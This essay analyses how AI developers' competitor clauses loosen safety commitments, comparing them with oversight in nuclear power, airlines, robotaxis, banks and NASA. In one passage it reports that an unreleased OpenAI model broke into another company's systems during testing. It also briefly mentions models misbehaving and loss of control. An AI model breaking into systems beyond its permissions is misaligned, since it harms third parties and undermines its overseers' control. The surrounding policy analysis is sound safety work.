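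Under Meta's definition, if Meta and a rival each release a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would count as critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the defense of an asbestos company whose worker was also exposed at four other companies' mines. If exposure at any two mines would have been enough to cause the disease, each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

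Microsoft's baseline can move without anyone deciding to move it, so Microsoft would have no decision to announce. When another developer publishes a stronger open model, a Microsoft model with the same abilities adds less to what is "currently available" and may drop below the threshold for extra safeguards. Amazon's baseline could move in the same way, although the only example Amazon gives is internet search.

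### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework set two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of dangers and chose to handle it through its usage rules and other policies.

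OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model could raise the overall danger and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the conditions for loosening those safeguards. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed. It would have to judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the framework itself, OpenAI also promised to share information supporting the claim that its safeguards were still stronger.

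These conditions offer some protection, because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards whenever it is unsure about a rival. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any company could do so reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Companies know far less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret. A team under pressure to launch could easily conclude that the rival's safeguards were weak.

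Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, published in March 2026, Tegmark argued that AI companies had themselves to blame for the race because they had stalled regulation for years. If he is right, companies that cite the race as a reason to loosen their safeguards helped create it.

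A company may find it easier to reinterpret a burdensome requirement than to invoke a competitor clause, in which case strict conditions on the clause accomplish little. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. It did not cite a rival to defend the release. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

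The April 2025 clause may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as still in preparation.

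### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic began with the strictest promise. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It could loosen this commitment only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it added a broader exception to this commitment. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because its contribution to the risk "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

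The February 2026 revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
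- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither of Anthropic's promises applies if even one careless competitor is near the front of the race, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safeguards. Without good evidence about its rivals, Anthropic does not have to delay, whereas OpenAI's clause does not let it loosen its safeguards. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows the size of its lead is only as careful as that lead allows. Anthropic's first promise is close to a company rule to do the same.

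Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

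Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. This argument is serious because testers would have a strong reason not to find a dangerous ability if finding one would force their company to stop while its rivals kept going. But the same argument would justify removing almost any rule with a painful consequence, and independent testing would address the pressure without removing the consequence.

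Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as quoted by Gallagher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later listed abandoning unilateral commitments among Anthropic's failings, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. California's law did not stop the revision because Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, so the fuller policy remained voluntary.

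The evidence about risk had, if anything, become more worrying. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Fear of falling behind prompted the change, not any single launch by a rival. Test stations in Chile had also become more lenient before their new competitor opened. Anthropic replaced part of what it removed. It must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve these reports, but if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must approve the report. The loss of the pause commitment looks like erosion, partly offset by better disclosure.

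The revised promises may soon matter. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and it counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected. Even then, the February wording would require a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, or that all of them were careful. The company can do more than its rules require, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November.

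### How the ratchet works

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, offer equally capable models, and 1,000 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon. Of these, 700 look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and the other 300 use whichever model they already have, 100 per firm. Careful safeguards let 1% of attempts through, and loose ones 5%. Firm A loosens its safeguards, and B and C use their competitor clauses to match it.

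| Situation | People who get help |
|---|---|
| All three firms are careful | 10 |
| A loosens | 42 |
| B matches A | 46 |
| C matches them both | 50 |
| A becomes careful again, alone | 46 |

B and C can each truthfully say that they raised the total by less than 10%, but the total is still five times its original level. The last row shows why the process is hard to reverse. Before B or C matched it, A could have prevented 32 of these cases by restoring its safeguards. Afterwards, it would prevent only four, since most of the people looking for weak safeguards would go to B or C. Each firm can then use the same argument, that its own effect is small, to explain why it has not restored its safeguards.

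The result depends on how people choose a model. If all 1,000 looked for the weakest one, B and C would add nothing by matching A, and the companies' reasoning would be right. If none of them did, B and C would each add as much risk as A had. Williams and colleagues doubt that dangerous users always know which model is weakest or can easily switch to it. Someone might also combine two models with different strengths, so a second unprotected model could help even someone who already had the first.

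For other harms, the marginal argument is much weaker. A person in distress does not search for the chatbot most likely to encourage suicide, so each company that loosens its safeguards endangers its own users. Loss of control is similar. If each unsafe model independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, three of them would have a combined chance of almost 3%.

Small steps can have the same effect. If each adjustment raises total risk by 5%, twelve of them raise it by about 80%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of "risk creep". Anthropic's policy also allows competition to strengthen safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model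 until it has.

### The case against stopping alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers the best defense of staying in the race. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety methods, attracting talented staff and making rivals copy its practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

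This defense is partly sound. Suppose 30,000 people in crisis are split evenly among three chatbots. A careful company's chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of its users, and the other two give one to 5% of theirs, for a total of 1,100 harmful answers. If the careful company shuts down and its users move to the other two chatbots, the total rises to 1,500.

But the total also rises to 1,500 if the careful company stays and matches its rivals. The example is a reason to stay in the market with strong safeguards, not to weaken them. To justify weakening them, the company has to show that it would otherwise lose so many customers or so much computing power that it would fall behind anyway. In the model of two competing firms, the one that kept its full review when the prize doubled did end up with less.

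Safeguards can require substantial computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models, introduced in August 2026, adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin. A developer with the same chips and no such monitoring could do more training. But strong safeguards can also bring in business. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI. Within days, however, Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts, Axios reported. This one case does not prove that customers reward caution in general, and few customers would notice if a developer took longer to test a model for biological weapons risks.

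The defense is therefore strongest when a rival really is as capable as the company but less careful, the safeguard is expensive, and the company's influence does more to make others safer than its progress does to speed them up. The last condition is the hardest to check. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he runs the company that benefits if people believe him.

### Notice, confirmation and a floor

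Companies would loosen safeguards in response to one another more slowly if each had to explain its changes publicly, ideally before they took effect. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and Anthropic must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' if it relies partly on marginal risk in a dangerous situation. But the law may discourage such openness. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognizes a risk and later weakens its protection will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer a baseline that shifts automatically with what rivals do.

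Notices should also expire. If B and C had to restore their safeguards after, say, 90 days unless they could justify the change again, A's return would once more make a large difference.

The claim that a rival's safeguards are weaker is the easiest to get wrong, so outside confirmation would help. An independent group could test both models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already run safety evaluations on each other's models. Neither company's clause requires such a check. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers one of its highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has also been able to request an external review.

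OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but the minimum protection this guarantees falls whenever the rival's protections weaken. If the rival lets 5% of attempts through, OpenAI could let 4.9% through and still keep its promise. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment on its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it will maintain or improve whatever others do. The 2026 version of its policy is stricter on this point than the one it replaced.

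A floor that only careful companies adopt leaves most of the risk in place. If B and C let no more than 2% of attempts through but A stays at 5%, 44 people get help, compared with 50 if B and C match A. If A also has to meet the floor, the number falls to 20.

Both companies now say they want rules that bind everyone. Amodei has proposed legislation on the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes shared safety standards. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A shared measure could make it easier to tell whether a rival's model has reached a dangerous level, but it would not show how well the rival has protected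 that model. A company needs to know both before using a competitor clause.

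## Outside controls that held and outside controls that failed

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want rules that bind every AI developer. Nuclear power and airlines have had industry-wide rules for decades. In both industries, US governments stopped setting prices and let companies compete, while a separate regulator kept its power over safety. Researchers have since checked whether safety suffered.

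### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, US nuclear plants mostly belonged to utilities that charged regulated prices based on their costs. When electricity markets opened to competition, about half the reactors passed to independent companies, which had to sell power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after the sales, with the half that stayed under price regulation. The study counted fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned events that pointed to a malfunction, and measured workers' exposure to radiation. All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, and that nobody can directly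 measure the risk of a catastrophe.

The reactors also ran for more of the year. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) linked deregulation and the accompanying mergers to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages.

The safety improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods for one measure, emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that competition made safety worse.

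A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses its owner roughly $1 million for each day it stands idle, based on figures in Taylor and Wolak (2012). *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* puts the cost of running a reactor at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the average market price at $50 to $60. That loss is a large L in the model of two competing firms, and an owner who neglected maintenance could face it within weeks, either because something broke or because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered a shutdown.

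High prices can also have the opposite effect. In summer 2011, prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the same reactor would earn about $3 million an hour. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner might then keep running a reactor that it would otherwise shut down for safety reasons. Hausman thinks the good results depended on a regulator that could close unsafe plants, and that they might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

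### Why reactor owners police one another

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly out of self-interest, because another accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, and there were other ways to make electricity. Joseph Rees' book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which Taylor and Wolak cite, quotes a utility's chief executive telling his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

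The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry and could not come from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on analysis.

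INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 would trigger a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-rated plants less and expected its customers to belong to INPO.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can work with a regulator that does, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and the owner responded poorly. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

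This system gave up some transparency to get candor. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but its inspectors wrote them in very tactful language because utility executives worried about who would read them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said this made discussions more open. The public can't see the grades, though INPO tells the NRC about serious problems.

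US reactors became safer and more reliable after 1979, but nobody has separated INPO's contribution from the effects of two other changes during those years. The NRC changed its oversight, and fewer, larger companies came to run the plants.

Self-policing has failed when no regulator backed it. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a voluntary program that the Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, letting large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed," after banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Electric utilities also persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

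### When the regulator weakens

A government can rewrite the NRC's rules, even though a company can't. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules and that the president settles any disagreements. President Trump fired one of the five commissioners in June 2025, and the agency lost more than 10% of its staff in a year. It also has new 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs, which could cause the same kind of last-minute approvals that Carpenter and colleagues found at the FDA. The administration says that overregulation has held nuclear power back for decades.

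The NRC has also cut its inspections of existing plants. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports cuts of about 38% in resources for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections. The NRC will still station at least two inspectors at every reactor. But after the current three-year cycle, it will stop running its own mock attacks on plants and instead watch the owners conduct their own exercises.

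Some of these cuts may be sensible, since several of the abandoned procedures had seldom found a problem. The agency also based its decision on the industry's good record, which is weaker evidence because inspections may be one reason the record is good. NASA's managers likewise took past success as proof of safety. More experienced inspectors seem to help a little. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that doubling inspectors' experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

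It is too early to know whether the cuts will cause harm. Hausman's results come from a period with a stronger regulator, so they are no longer good evidence of how competition affects US reactors.

### Airlines after 1978

The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, but the FAA went on regulating safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the evidence, found that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accidents had already been falling at about that pace, so the improvement continued under competition but should not be credited to it.

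Accidents that began with equipment failure fell even faster, by 71%, although some airlines were doing less maintenance. One study of 42 jet engines found that airlines left them in service longer between workshop visits, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down. This looks like a sensible revision, because the airlines saved money without a measurable loss of safety.

New airlines had a mixed safety record. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about one in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. Most studies that also counted nonfatal accidents found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. One found that they had half as many accidents, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely.

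Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, provide some evidence that the regulator mattered. The FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance around the time of deregulation. The airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error and weather.

Passengers were a much weaker control. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about one in three travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the aircraft for two weeks, but bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks. The manufacturer had suffered more after a 1979 crash, when its shares fell by about 10% in four days and by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Because customers soon return, a company has a small L if losing them is its only risk.

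Airlines under financial strain had more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. When an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so differences in management between airlines don't fully explain it. Among the smaller airlines, a margin ten percentage points lower was associated with 23% to 32% more accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect.

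A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. According to BYU News, a researcher named Madsen found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the company's target. Airlines were safer when profits were far above or below it. This fits the theory that managers cut corners to meet a target only when it is within reach, though Madsen doubted that they did so consciously.

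The FAA's rules kept competition from making flying more dangerous on average, but individual airlines' safety still varied with their finances. The FAA also delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, so the protection it provided depended on how much of the checking it did itself.

### Robotaxis and the California permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls driverless cars through permits. A company needs one permit to test with a human driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. In 2023, General Motors' Cruise was competing in San Francisco with Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

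On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended the company's permits for public service and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the agency can suspend permits immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk, and that a suspension has no set length. KQED reported that the DMV also acted because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. In Boeing's case, by contrast, the House committee found no rule that required the company to give the FAA its worst simulator result.

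The California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, had been more permissive. San Francisco had asked it to impose safety requirements before letting the companies expand. According to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the commission instead allowed unlimited expansion. The DMV could act separately, so it was able to suspend Cruise's vehicles despite the commission's permission.

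Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them the following May, after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. This first safeguard was Waymo's own, and the company decided for itself when it had fixed the problem. Freeway rides resumed first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the agency acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo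 said there were no injuries or collisions at the Route 101 site. It then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

The DMV acted within six days, before anyone had died. It moved quickly partly because it could restrict only freeway driving and leave Waymo's city service running. A regulator that can only shut down a whole business will hesitate over a problem that has not yet injured anyone.

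The case is weaker evidence about competition. A California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so it had little direct competition in the state, and no public evidence links its return to freeways to a rival. The case does show that a company acting in good faith can wrongly believe it has fixed a problem. Waymo can't lift the ban by changing its internal rules, because the DMV decides when its cars may return.

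### Meta's privacy order

The Federal Trade Commission's 2020 order also came from outside the company and is legally binding, yet it did not stop Meta from planning to automate most of its risk assessments. The order is strict about what triggers a privacy review and what record Meta must keep, but it gives the company much more freedom to choose what standard to apply, how much time to allow and who decides.

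The order's provision on these reviews does not require a human to conduct them, so an instant answer from software arguably counts as a review, and the software can produce the record. Meta could therefore move these decisions from people to software without asking the commission to amend the order. The assessor could still object that automated reviews miss too much, but only after products had launched.

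The stricter order the commission proposed in 2023 would have closed much of this gap. Meta could not have launched anything new until an outside assessor accepted its privacy program, so rewriting internal procedures would not have been enough.

Meta kept separate oversight for products and data in the European Union, at its Irish headquarters, most likely because of European law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year, and also before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for yearly independent audits, and they face fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. The law does not forbid automated reviews, and the Irish staff still work for Meta. But the law gives Meta a reason to keep people who can answer to a European regulator, and American users do not get the same protection.

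### What AI laws require before a launch

Three laws now cover the release of the most capable AI models, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. None requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before release.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Can a company comply by rewriting its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only partly |
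| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Mostly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Mostly |

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer writes its own framework and defines how much risk it will accept, so it has room to loosen its rules. But it must send the framework to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model before release.

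The duty to reduce severe risks also comes from the law, not the company's framework. If the European Commission finds that a developer has set its limits too loosely, it can demand changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it is still unclear whether it will use them against a popular model. The possible fines are large enough to matter, since a company with $200 billion in revenue could owe $6 billion.

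SB 53 works differently because it holds a company to promises that the company wrote. A large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not cover promises in a separate, voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's former commitment to pause. It may even discourage strict promises, because each one is another that a company could be fined for breaking. A $1 million fine is also small for a company like Meta, which would earn that much in about nine minutes at its 2025 rate of profit.

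The law still makes erosion easier to see. A company that loosens its framework because of a rival has to give a public reason, and it cannot legally make false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Outsiders could use those explanations to run the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, which compares the dates of policy changes with the dates of rivals' launches.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No company could have changed that standard by editing a document. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

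Plans for the US government to vet models before release could add the approval step that all three laws lack. Government testers have examined some models before launch since 2024, but under voluntary agreements, so a developer can release a model whatever the testers find. Binding vetting would work like a reactor license only if the government set the standard and could refuse approval. If officials merely checked that a model met its developer's own framework, the developer could still pass by weakening the framework. The NRC's recent history is also a warning that a government eager for faster launches can weaken its own vetting.

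Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the AI industry. A company could not meet that body's standards by rewriting its own rules, but the companies might loosen the standards together if they controlled its board, as utility executives control INPO's. Many of INPO's members were utilities with their own territories, so one could lend its engineers to inspect another without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same users, so they would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers an unreleased model, which is one reason to use independent evaluators instead.

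A disaster at one AI company threatens the others only if it would lead governments to restrict them all. Governments could do that after an attack with an AI-designed weapon. They are less likely to do it after a chatbot harms a teenager, because the public may blame only that company and its rivals may gain users. Taylor and Wolak point out that banks never feared being punished together as much as reactor owners did, because people considered finance essential. The more the economy depends on AI, the less AI developers will fear being shut down together, and the more a standards body would need a regulator that can stop a launch.

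## Structures inside companies that kept their authority

A company can also give its own reviewers power that its managers can't easily take back. The best measurements of whether this works come from banks, where the chief risk officer has a job much like a launch reviewer's. Other executives want to make loans and trades, and the risk officer is supposed to object when the bank is taking on too much risk.

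### Bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies on a risk management index. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five highest-paid people, and was paid more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had a member with banking experience. They combined these measures into a single number because the measures tend to rise and fall together.

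Pay is a rough measure of an officer's independence. Companies disclose it, and it gives some idea of how much the officer matters to the other executives, but the index can't show whether the officer ever stopped a deal.

Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities issued by private firms, which were then taking business from Fannie Mae. They also had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* adds that fewer of their loans went bad during the crisis and that their shares performed better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also tended to have higher profits relative to assets in later years. Strong risk officers probably kept their banks out of some deals, but they don't seem to have made the banks less profitable overall.

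Banks with strong risk officers may have avoided the worst losses because they were already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself between 2000 and 2008, which removes lasting differences such as a conservative culture. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risks had influenced its later choice of controls. The result held, but neither check would account for a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the risky securities in the same year. Conversely, a bank in a dangerous business may hire a strong risk officer because it needs one, which would make such officers look less useful than they are.

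Banks that strengthened their controls under pressure from regulators provide a partial check, since they did not act purely by choice. *Risk governance* finds that US banks performed significantly better after regulators intervened and their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. But a rule can also produce a risk officer who has no influence. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply and still treat the requirement as a nuisance.

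### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had about 450 people in its risk department that spring. It also had a limit on the size of any single transaction. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that Lehman's managers decided in late 2006 to disregard this limit because it had prevented profitable deals. Lehman then closed dozens of transactions far above it. Courthouse News reported that Valukas also said Lehman raised its risk limits when it kept exceeding them.

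In 2007, Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, resisted raising the amount of risk the firm would accept. According to Financial Training Partners' *Lehman's Worst Offense*, Lehman replaced her that year with its chief financial officer, who had no experience in risk management. The firm also paid employees mainly for revenue, although its managers were supposed to take risk into account.

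By the summer of 2007, some executives worried that Lehman could not fund everything it had agreed to buy. One of them, Ian Lowitt, observed that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

Lehman's executives controlled both the bank's risk limits and the chief risk officer's job, so they could lift the limits and remove the officer when the market made taking risks most tempting. From outside, the bank could still easily have looked safe, because it had hundreds of risk staff and a well-regarded chief risk officer.

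### NASA after *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it, as they had once accepted damaged O-rings.

After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, investigators criticized NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority. Whatever NASA repaired afterward did not last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety system in its place, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once strong program.

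The board recommended an independent technical authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained why, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the recommendations published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to the shuttle's technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the shuttle program could not cut its budget.

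NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before flights resumed in July 2005. Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's administrator that April, soon replaced it with a system run through the agency's field centers, with separate lines for engineering, safety and crew health. The people who held this authority still did not depend on the shuttle program for their funding, and they could appeal disagreements up to the administrator, who could overrule them.

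In June 2006, NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled the agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer, who had both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off the tank. Griffin explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, since they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. *Discovery* returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right.

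Griffin's decision was very different from the one NASA's managers made before *Challenger*, because the person at the top heard the objection directly and had to defend his reasons in public. At Google, by contrast, it is unclear whether the senior leaders who approved Bard ever saw the recommendation to block it.

In February 2009, engineers persuaded NASA to postpone a shuttle launch. A fuel valve had broken on an earlier flight, and after a review of nearly 14 hours, nobody could yet show that another break would be harmless. The shuttle flew in March. The people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe, a rule NASA had stopped enforcing by 1986.

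The shuttle made 22 flights after *Columbia* without losing another crew, but that is weak evidence that the new system made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights. At that rate, it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

### What helps authority last

Reviewers need a boss who does not run the product they review. If the messaging company's head of youth safety reports to the vice president who wants to launch the memory feature, her objection may never reach anyone above that vice president. A reporting line to the board would let her raise it there.

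Reviewers also need the authority to stop a launch, for example through a release system that blocks a feature until a reviewer signs off. Someone more senior may still have to settle hard cases, as NASA's administrator did.

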